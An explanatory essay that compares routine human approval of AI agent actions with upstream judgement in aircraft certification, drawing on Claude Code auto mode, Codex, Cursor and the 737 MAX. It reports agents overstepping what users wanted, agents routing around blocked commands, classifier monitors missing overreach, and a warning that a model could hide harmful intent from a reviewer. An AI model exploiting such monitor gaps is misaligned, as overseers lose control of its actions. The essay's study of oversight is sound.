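# Where human judgement sits when approval of AI actions becomes routine, with evidence from aircraft certification

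## How approval becomes routine, and how aircraft are approved

Human oversight of AI means having people supervise an automated system and correct it when it goes wrong. For AI systems that take actions, such as editing files, sending messages or moving money, oversight often takes the form of per-action approval, in which the system proposes an action and a person approves or rejects it just before the system carries it out. People can also use upstream judgement, which means deciding before the system starts work whether it is fit for the job, what limits it must keep to, and which later changes need a fresh decision. Aviation authorities have worked this way for decades, and their record is among the best-documented evidence on how far such decisions can replace a person watching each action.

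Suppose an office worker reviews fifty near-identical requests from an AI system every day, and one request in a thousand is harmful. In a working year of 250 days, she sees 12,500 requests, of which 12 or 13 are harmful. If she catches every harmful request, she approves 99.9 per cent of the total. If she has stopped reading and approves everything, she approves 100 per cent. Her approval rate is therefore nearly the same in both cases. The value of her review depends on the share of harmful requests she would stop, which a log of approvals does not show. Where developers have measured it, users of coding agents approve nearly everything, but a high approval rate is as consistent with careful review of a good system as it is with a reviewer who has stopped reading.

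### Why reviewers stop looking

Psychologists have reason to suspect the second explanation. Studies of radar operators in the 1940s showed that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as the watch goes on. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed later experiments on people working with automated aids and described two overlapping problems. Complacency sets in when a person's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the aid's output instead of checking for oneself. It leads to errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice.

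Experts were susceptible as well as novices. Simple practice did not cure complacency, training and instructions did not prevent automation bias, and the bias affected teams as well as individuals. This research long predates language models, so applying it to someone reading an AI system's written requests takes some extrapolation. But the conditions are fairly similar, because a person who clears approval prompts in between other work is dividing their attention in the way that breeds complacency. The older finding about long watches is probably more relevant to a full-time reviewer with nothing else to do.

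### What the law asks of an overseer

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes "human in the loop" as quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy, from the White House's national framework to state bills.

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they do harm. In his reading of the evidence, people cannot correct algorithms in the way the policies expect. Requiring human oversight therefore makes a faulty algorithm look supervised, which helps an agency justify adopting it and lets the agency and its supplier blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

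One can accept the first step of Green's argument and still doubt the conclusion, because even a poor reviewer catches some errors. If the agency would have bought the system anyway, catching those errors is pure gain. Green's case is strongest where the promise of a reviewer persuades the agency to adopt the system. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that people can do the oversight it has planned for them. He also proposes that the public should be able to review that justification.

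The European Union's AI Act goes into more detail about what an overseer needs. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text as amended to July 2026, applies to "high-risk" systems. The company that supplies such a system (the provider) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It must also hand the system over to the organisation that will use it (the deployer) in a state that enables the overseers to do the following:

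- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely by biometric data, the deployer may act on a match only after two competent people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. None of these duties applies yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in its Annex I.

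Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. But if, as the psychology suggests, training and instructions do not prevent the bias, a warning in the manual is unlikely to do much. The article does not explicitly require proof that reviewers catch errors, although a strict reading of "effectively" might imply this requirement.

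### When a yes counts as a judgement

A more useful standard would set conditions that an organisation can test. The reviewer needs enough information about the proposed action to tell whether it is harmful. To test this, the organisation can give a skilled colleague only what the approval screen shows and see whether the colleague can sort known good requests from known bad ones. The reviewer also needs competence, which can be measured by giving her the same trial with full information. She needs enough time, which can be checked by comparing how long she spends on a request with how long a careful reading takes. She must be able to refuse in practice, which can be checked from the record of past refusals and what happened to the people who made them. Her refusal must also change the outcome, which it does not if the system reaches the same result by another route or a colleague approves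 the same request a minute later. An organisation can test most of these conditions at once by slipping known bad requests into a reviewer's normal work and counting how many she catches.

Article 14 covers four of these conditions in some form but contains nothing about time. Green has identified this gap as a practical problem. He told the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and "have many cases to review", as quoted in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

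Philosophers came to similar ideas through the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) start from the point that a person can be in the loop without having control, as when they only press a button by reflex when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

Their tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts, so that if either had been different, the behaviour would have been different too. They adapt this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, on which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. One of their examples is an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies without a mistake until someone noticed that it was responding to the snow in the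 background of the wolf pictures. It would have misclassified a husky in snow. The office worker with her fifty requests passes the same test only if she would have refused a request had it been harmful. Someone who approves everything fails this test, even though she is right 99.9 per cent of the time.

Their other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. This overlaps with competence but adds a sense of ownership, which the testable conditions above leave out. The paper describes how ownership can be lost even when everyone acts in good faith. Programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will make the morally important decisions. Commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, so no one both understands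 it and feels answerable for its effects. Per-action approval risks the same problem if the supplier counts on the reviewer to catch mistakes and the reviewer assumes that the supplier has tested the product.

Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that human control requires a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Others think it is enough for a commander to follow a proper targeting procedure before deployment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the second group that people can exercise control through earlier decisions. But they doubt that existing procedures achieve this, because a commander would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, the robustness of its software and the training of its operators, among much else, and nobody can assume that commanders are able to. Their position supports relying on earlier judgement only where the person making it has the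 understanding that the final reviewer lacks. They add that control does not guarantee good conduct, because a system can faithfully carry out somebody's bad intentions.

Upstream judgement comes in three kinds. Qualification is deciding, on stated evidence, that a system is fit for a defined use. A driving examiner does this when she passes a learner, whose car licence does not extend to lorries. Rule-setting is writing the limits, priorities and exceptions that the system must follow. A bank customer does this by capping daily card payments, so that the bank need not ring about each purchase. Change control is deciding which modifications need fresh approval, and then giving or refusing it. For example, a homeowner can repaint a wall without asking anyone but needs permission to knock down a load-bearing one.

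### How an aircraft design gets its approval

On a modern airliner, computers turn the pilot's inputs into movements of the control surfaces many times a second. No official could approve each of these commands, so the authority approves the design that produces them. Aviation still relies on people at the point of action, and safety assessments often depend on pilots responding to a failure. Pilots make judgements about the flight, but they and everyone else on board rely on decisions that other people made years earlier about how the equipment behaves.

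The central decision is whether to issue a type certificate, an authority's approval of an aircraft design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes this decision. Each aircraft also needs separate approval confirming that it matches the design and is in a condition to fly safely. The FAA's *How it Works* (2026) divides the process into seven phases, from a first briefing to the approval of mass production.

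Early in the process, the FAA fixes the certification basis, the list of requirements that a particular design must meet. Under the eCFR's *Part 21*, the American rules on certification procedures, the list normally consists of the regulations in force on the day of application, so the manufacturer can design to stable requirements. An application for a large airliner lasts five years unless the FAA agrees that the project needs longer, and a manufacturer who overruns has to accept more recent rules.

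If the FAA finds that a "novel or unusual design feature" makes the existing standards inadequate for a product, it writes special conditions for that product, intended to provide the same level of safety as the ordinary rules. It issues them through its rulemaking procedure, so anyone can read them, including competitors and pilots' unions.

The manufacturer then drafts certification plans that set out its means of compliance with each regulation, which may be test, analysis, inspection or simulation. The FAA evaluates the plans and settles the acceptance criteria before the main testing starts, so the grounds for refusal are set before anyone has results to defend. The manufacturer must show that the design complies and sign a statement saying so, and the FAA must find that it does. Once the manufacturer has shown that a test article matches the design, it may not alter the article before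 presenting it to the FAA unless the agency agrees. Even a design that meets every listed requirement can fail, because the FAA must also find that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category.

### One in a billion

For aircraft systems, much of the evidence concerns what happens when something breaks. Engineers list the failure conditions and sort them by severity, and conditions with worse effects must be rarer. The classes below follow the small-aircraft standard, as summarised by Lectromec, an engineering firm. The figures are for large aircraft, as restated by Sofema Aviation (2024), a training company.

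| Severity | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | "Probable" |
| Major | Clearly reduced safety margins | "Remote" |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | "Extremely remote": about 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | "Extremely improbable": about 1 in a billion or less |

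The billion comes from a piece of rough arithmetic, which the International Federation of Airworthiness lays out. Start from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from all system failures together. Assume that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Each one then gets a hundredth of the allowance:

$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}$$

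The hundred is an assumed round number. ASTM, a standards body, defines "extremely improbable" in words, as an event that nobody expects during the entire operational life of all aircraft of one type. This definition agrees fairly well with the numerical limit. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, accumulates 90 million hours, in which a failure condition exactly at the limit would occur an average of 0.09 times. If all hundred conditions were at the limit, though, the average total would be nine.

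Nobody can confirm such a rate by flying, because the same fleet would need more than 300 years to log a billion hours, so engineers calculate it instead. If a function is lost only when two independent channels fail within the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of losing it in any given hour is one in ten billion. But if a single faulty connector can disable both channels, they are not independent, and the true chance may be thousands of times higher. A separate rule guards against such underestimates. In Sofema Aviation's restatement of the European version, designers must assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however unlikely that is. The FAA's 1988 guidance, *AC 25.1309-1A*, adds that such a failure should not prevent continued safe flight and landing.

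The FAA does not always require a probability calculation. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the circular that replaced the 1988 guidance, the agency says it could not define suitable scenarios for emergency evacuation equipment because too many factors can lead to an evacuation. For that equipment, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. In the same circular, the FAA describes its methods as a supplement to the "engineering and operational judgment" on which any showing of compliance rests. The calculations therefore constrain expert judgement without replacing it, and a sceptic who wants to check the result has to check the assumptions behind it.

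Design mistakes call for another approach. Unlike wear in a bearing, a software error is present in every copy and produces the same wrong output whenever the triggering conditions occur, so a failure rate for it means little. Engineers instead assign a development assurance level, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, down to E, where it would have no effect on safety. The level determines how rigorously developers must write requirements, review them, trace them into the code and test the result. At level A, people who did not produce the work must check much of it, and the tests must show that each condition in a software decision can change its outcome. All of this is evidence of how carefully the software was developed. It is reasonable to infer from that care that the software has few errors, but the inference is harder to make when a system's behaviour comes from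 training data, which is why regulators are drafting separate rules for machine learning.

### Who does the judging, and when they judge again

The FAA lets approved people inside the manufacturer find that requirements are met, so its own staff do not examine every drawing. Its certification handbook, *Order 8110.4C* (2017), applies to these designated individuals and organisations as well as to FAA employees, and tells them all to supplement the instructions with "good judgment". The *FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification* (2017) described a move towards "progressively less direct involvement" of the agency in a manufacturer's compliance work. The case for this is sensible, because the engineers who designed a system know it best and officials can spend their time on whatever is new or critical. The weakness is that the person making the finding is paid by the company that wants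 the certificate, a conflict that became notorious after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

Outsiders can read the regulations and the special conditions, but the test reports and safety analyses mostly stay between the manufacturer and the authority. Service experience provides a later check. Under Part 21, a certificate holder must report listed kinds of failure within 24 hours of determining that they occurred. The list includes fires caused by a malfunction and the failure of more than one airspeed instrument in a single flight.

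A certificate covers the design as the authority examined it, but manufacturers constantly change their designs. American rules call a change minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that bears on airworthiness. Every other change is major. A manufacturer can get a minor change approved by a method agreed with the FAA before submitting the supporting data, but for a major change it must show compliance again for whatever the change affects. If the FAA finds that a change is extensive enough to require a substantially complete new investigation of the design, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate. Someone has to judge whether an effect is appreciable before the detailed analysis exists, and that judgement determines how closely anyone else will examine the change.

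## Permission prompts in a coding agent

In 2026, many software developers who used Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, moved from approving each of its actions themselves to letting an automatic check do it. Anthropic published figures on how well each arrangement works. A coding agent is a program built around a language model that reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands on the developer's computer. A command can do anything from listing a folder to erasing a database, so Claude Code originally asked the developer before every command and every file edit.

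In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which a second language model, the classifier, checks actions before they run and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Auto mode began as an optional preview on one plan and became available to all users in July. On 14 August, Anthropic started making it the default for new sessions on most paid plans, though Enterprise customers still had to opt in. A later release extended the default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Developers can still switch back to approving actions themselves.

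### Yes to almost everything

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. As with the office worker's approval log, the figure can't show that by itself. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's rival agent, Codex, approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives. This is higher than the rate for human users, even though the reviewer is a program and can't get tired.

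The refusals are no more informative. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, a user who rejects 3 per cent turns down 30 requests for every dangerous one she receives, so she must be rejecting most of them for some other reason.

A more telling comparison is with the plans that Claude Code can also submit for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39 per cent of them. Many of these rejections are probably because users wanted the work done differently, rather than because they thought the plan was dangerous, but they do suggest that people read plans.

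One likely reason is that plans contain more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval screens across products and finds that plans and previews of file changes carry the most information, while the most common prompt is a raw, single-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents damaging people's files, traces 31 of them partly to uninformative prompts. One such prompt was a request for permission to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains, so even an alert user can't make a sound decision without opening the file.

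### A planted command

To find out whether reviewers catch anything, someone has to run a seeded test, which means slipping known bad items into their normal work and counting how many they catch. Airports run seeded tests on X-ray screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer, but never ran the command. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

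The testers also caught fewer of the planted commands as a session went on, falling from about 17 per cent early on to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Research on automation bias and long periods of monitoring would predict the testers' decline.

According to Anthropic, the classifier missed 116 commands, and testers caught only six of them, or about one in twenty. Using the testers as a second line of defence would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

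There are good reasons to distrust the exact numbers. Anthropic was evaluating its own product shortly before making it the default. The testers were paid to finish a session and had no code of their own to lose, so they may have clicked faster than someone whose database was at risk. The commands swapped in from outside were unrelated to the task, which may have made them easier to catch for a classifier that compares actions with the user's request. Anthropic also doesn't report how many safe prompts the testers or the classifier refused, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100 per cent.

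Even if developers working on their own projects were four times as vigilant as the testers, they would still catch only 54 per cent, well short of the classifier. Low stakes also don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

People can do much better than 13.6 per cent under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions or buying a 25-dollar lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven overreaching actions. More than a third of the actions went beyond the request, the exercise took about 11 minutes, and the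 screen described each action in ordinary words, including the amount or recipient. The two studies differ in too many ways to say which difference matters most.

An employer could run the same kind of test on its own staff, but one planted request per person would measure the group and reveal almost nothing about any one person. If a reviewer misses 20 planted requests out of 20, her true catch rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At one a week, those 20 requests would take nearly five months. Planting them more often would shorten the test, but it would also make bad requests less rare and might keep her more alert than usual.

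Anthropic also offers evidence from real use, though it is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the manually approved sessions and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But these are shares of flagged sessions only, and the order could reverse across all sessions. If there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, and the safety systems flagged 100 manual ones and 300 in auto mode, such harm would have occurred in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode ones. Auto mode was also still optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have differed from the rest in skill or in the work they did.

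### How often something gets through

Let $n$ be the number of requests a day, $p$ the share that are dangerous and $c$ the share of dangerous ones that the reviewer catches. The average time between misses is then

$$\frac{1}{n\,p\,(1-c)}\ \text{days}$$

The table takes 100 requests a day and assumes that one in 1,000 is dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests caught | Working days between misses |
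|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 10 |
| Tester after 50 prompts | 5% | 10.5 |
| Tester, average | 13.6% | 12 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 12 |
| Classifier, tester study | 89% | 91 |

At the testers' average rate, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day gains less than two days over having no review. The rate of one in 1,000 is a guess, but whatever the true rate, about eight times as many dangerous requests get past the average tester as get past the classifier in the last row.

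That advantage shrinks if people respond by giving the agent more to do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic, describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who keeps three or four sessions running in parallel and leaves agents working overnight. If agents took eight times as many actions, as many dangerous ones would get through as before. At a company with 50 developers making 100 requests each, the classifier would still miss a dangerous action roughly every two days.

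In March, Anthropic found that the classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions. At the same 100 requests a day, this would mean a false alarm every two or three days and a correct block every eleven days. More than four in five blocks would be mistakes, and a person who had to rule on each one could soon get used to approving them without checking. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model passed its doubtful cases to a person. The model escalated every out-of-bounds action, and people approved 46 per cent of them.

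### How the automatic check works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from the time of the launch, and the current manual page, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, describe the process. An action goes through these steps until one of them settles it:

1. Claude Code applies the rules that the user or their organisation has written. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the action through.
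2. Actions that only read information go ahead, and so do edits to files inside the project folder, apart from some protected files. The developer can inspect and undo the edits later.
3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, which answers yes or no in a single word. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier examines it again, this time writing out its reasoning before it answers.
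5. If the classifier still objects, the refusal goes back to the agent, which usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the person.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't sway the classifier toward a bad decision. It removes the contents because an attacker may have planted instructions in them, which is known as prompt injection. As a result, the classifier loses some context. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier's input doesn't show whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

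In aviation, a monitor is expected to be more trusted than the system it monitors. The coding agent's monitor, however, is another language model from the same company, so it is important to know how often the monitor fails.

### What it misses

At launch, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an employee wanted. The fast filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of them and blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions. Adding the reasoned stage cut false alarms to 0.4 per cent but raised misses to 17 per cent. Some rise in misses was inevitable, because the second stage can only release actions that the filter has stopped. Anthropic's engineers accepted more than twice as many misses to reduce false alarms to about a twentieth of their earlier level, a human judgement about risk that applies to every user of the product.

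With so few cases, the true miss rate could lie anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because the cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

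Later, Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The 7 per cent figure includes both attacks Anthropic had studied and attacks it had never seen. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of what the old one had missed and missed about 2 per cent of what the old one had caught.

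A test from outside the company gave a much worse result. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but its limits were not, such as how much an agent should delete in a clean-up. Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the actions that overstepped. One cause was the second step in the list above, which lets edits to project files bypass the classifier. These edits made up more than a third of all the actions that changed something, and agents often used them to get the effect of an unavailable command. Among the actions that did reach the classifier, it still missed 70.3 per cent of those that overstepped and wrongly blocked 31.9 per cent of the acceptable ones.

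Ji and colleagues say that their workload differs from Anthropic's and that the results don't contradict each other, which seems right. Their test also predates Anthropic's later improvements. But it shows that a single catch rate can't describe either the classifier or a person. The classifier does well on plainly wrong commands and poorly when the user hasn't stated the limits.

Anthropic reports that none of 720 prompt injection attacks by the testing firm Trajectory Labs succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But fewer than one in a thousand succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check at all, so the models themselves account for most of the resistance. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the independent developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompting but wants more outside confirmation. He doubts that any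 version could stop a malicious software package whose installation looks like an ordinary part of the job.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which serve real customers. In its article launching auto mode, it conceded that the feature is arguably a step backwards for someone who really checks every action.

### Other companies' agents

OpenAI's figures for Codex look similar. Codex runs most commands in a sandbox, a restricted area with no network access, and needs approval only to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 needed approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found another way in four of those seven cases, so a person had to answer three requests instead of 720. The reviewer caught 90.3 per cent of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions.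 Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer offers no protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could make a harmful request look harmless.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has also made an automatic reviewer the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4 per cent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 per cent of conversations are interrupted at least once. They give no catch rate. Neither company reports a seeded test of its users, so the only figure for how badly developers review an agent's commands comes from Anthropic.

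### The decisions that people still make

With the classifier in place, human judgement goes into what it counts as dangerous. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* sets out four lists, all written in ordinary prose:

- The trust boundary names the code repositories, storage and web domains that count as inside the organisation. By default, it includes only the project folder and the online repositories linked to it.
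- Block rules cover actions such as overwriting shared history or releasing software to customers. A user can override one by asking for that exact action.
- Exceptions permit actions that a block rule would otherwise stop.
- Hard denials hold whatever the user asks for. The built-in one forbids sending private data outside the boundary.

Someone also has to decide which past actions were mistakes, because those labels determine what a test can measure. Cursor's team labelled 6,122 actions from its own developers' sessions and had to revise the set whenever it changed its policy. The team ran the same case repeatedly, and if the classifier allowed it six times and blocked it four, they usually concluded that the policy's writers had left something vague.

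Some users make these decisions carefully. Vorwerck describes a manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, who set auto mode never to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each command when he works on production systems. Both still approve a few actions themselves where a mistake would be serious, so they have few enough prompts to read each one properly.

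### Careless rules

People can write permission rules as thoughtlessly as they approve prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of people using Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. According to Anthropic, 5 per cent allow any command and another 43 per cent allow anything that starts with the name of a programming language's interpreter, such as Python. The second kind of rule is hardly narrower than the first, since a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule has allowed almost anything to run without a prompt. If they are shares of rule-writers, about half have.

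OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff, a "sizable minority" of whom let Codex run every command beginning with "python" without approval. People probably write these rules in the same distracted moments in which they approve single actions. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study, found that 13 of its 16 users chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts. Unlike a single approval, a careless rule keeps letting actions through until someone removes it.

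Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules. Narrower ones still apply, and a command that matches one skips the classifier even if it includes a destructive option that the rule's author never considered. Users can prevent this with a setting that sends every shell command to the classifier, but it is off by default.

The newer lists also have pitfalls. If a user adds a block rule without the marker that keeps the defaults, every built-in block rule disappears. A developer's exception can override an organisation's block rule, so an administrator who wants a firm limit has to use a separate deny setting. Claude Code also offers to draft the trust boundary by scanning the user's project and recent commands. The user accepts or discards the draft as a whole, so the most important of these decisions becomes another approval prompt.

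People asked to write rules in advance may still put off the decision. One group in Yan's experiment set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that came back to them. Overall, they blocked about 40 per cent of such actions, compared with 59.6 per cent for people who had no rules and judged each action as it came. Yan added some participants to the rule-writing group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is slightly less reliable than a fully randomised one. One possible explanation is that people who have written a rule feel they have already dealt with the risk.

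Most teams may not have written any permission rules for their agents. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) reports that in a search of 10,008 code repositories, fewer than 1 per cent of the files that configure agents set any limits on permissions. The paper also cites a financial start-up that had begun to require a second person's approval before new code entered its main version. Over twelve weeks, 71 of 263 such changes had only an approval that an agent had submitted through the technical lead's account.

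Anthropic also changes the built-in rules, often from one release to the next. Before version 2.1.203, the classifier blocked sending code directly to a project's main branch. Since version 2.1.211, it has allowed this by default, though it still checks the content for things like passwords. Users who keep the defaults get these changes when they update.

Outsiders can check part of this, because Anthropic describes the changes in its manual and a single command prints the current rules in full. Its two articles on the evidence omit the planted commands and the 52 real cases, so the articles aren't enough to repeat the tests. The FAA and a manufacturer agree on acceptance criteria before the main testing begins, but Anthropic names no miss rate that would have made it keep the old default.

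## The Boeing 737 MAX and a change that was not fully reassessed

The Boeing 737 MAX went through a far stricter approval process than any coding agent, under published rules and with an outside authority that could refuse it. Even so, two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights, a flight-control function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) had wrongly pushed the nose down. MCAS was conventional software without machine learning, but it is relevant here because the upstream judgements about it failed and investigators later reconstructed them in unusual detail.

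### What MCAS did

The MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 Next Generation. Boeing's early tests and analysis suggested that the larger engines would spoil the handling at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing added MCAS, which tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down when the angle of attack rose too far in manual flight with the flaps up. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, gives two reasons for adding it. Boeing had to meet rules on how the controls feel near a stall, and it needed the MAX to handle so much like the older model that pilots would not have to train in a simulator.

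Each aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on each flight. On Lion Air flight 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS therefore kept lowering the nose unnecessarily. The pilots could reverse the nose-down trim with their electric trim switches, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they let go. Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts nose-down trim on a 737, but it did not stop MCAS.

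Another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the night before. They regained control by cutting off the stabiliser's electric trim, a remedy that they found after 3 minutes 40 seconds and 12 MCAS activations and that the crew of flight 610 never found.

### Why Boeing thought one sensor was enough

In late 2012, Boeing used pilots in a simulator to judge what would happen if MCAS moved the stabiliser by mistake. The company rated the failure "major" in normal flight, two steps below catastrophic. The simulation reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not a false high sensor reading that could cause it, so the pilots judged the failure without the distraction of the other warnings such a reading triggers. These include the stick shaker, which noisily vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree.

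The rating determined how much further analysis Boeing had to do. For a failure rated hazardous or catastrophic, Boeing would have had to analyse which component faults, alone or together, could cause it. A failure rated major required no such analysis and was allowed to happen as often as once in 100,000 flight hours, compared with once in 10 million for a hazardous one.

KNKT estimates, from a single failure, that a sensor failed about once per million hours on the MAX. That rate is acceptable for a major failure but ten times too high for a hazardous one. Boeing's records for the 737 show 25 stick-shaker activations around take-off in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours, mostly because of faulty angle-of-attack sensors. At that rate, one sensor might just have been reliable enough for a hazardous failure, but about a hundred times too unreliable for a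 catastrophic one. A higher severity rating was therefore what would most likely have led Boeing or the FAA to reject the design.

Boeing did rate a false activation as hazardous in the more extreme manoeuvres outside normal flight. To reach the required probability of one in 10 million, it multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions. The system itself then had to achieve only one in 10,000. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, questioned this step. The team thought the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and should not be used in this kind of calculation.

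### The four-second pilot

Boeing's rating also depended on how quickly a pilot would respond. FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second to recognise a malfunction and three more to react, and manufacturers seem to have adopted those four seconds as a design assumption. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so Boeing expected the stabiliser to move a little over one degree before the pilot responded.

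The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported the four seconds. The three-second reaction time goes back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In FAA studies, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. NASA researchers found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance suggests, even when they expected the event. Manufacturers had to justify their recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so Boeing could use the standard figure without producing evidence.

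Boeing had assumed that pilots would hold the nose up and promptly trim away the force on the column. The Lion Air captain pulled back on the column within two seconds of the first activation, but he did not use the electric trim until about ten seconds after the activation began. The next time, he took eight seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined such assumptions and the effect of several alerts sounding at once, then made seven recommendations to the FAA.

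### The change of March 2016

Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed. In March 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit at those speeds to 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser can move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two activations could push it to its limit if the pilot did not correct the first.

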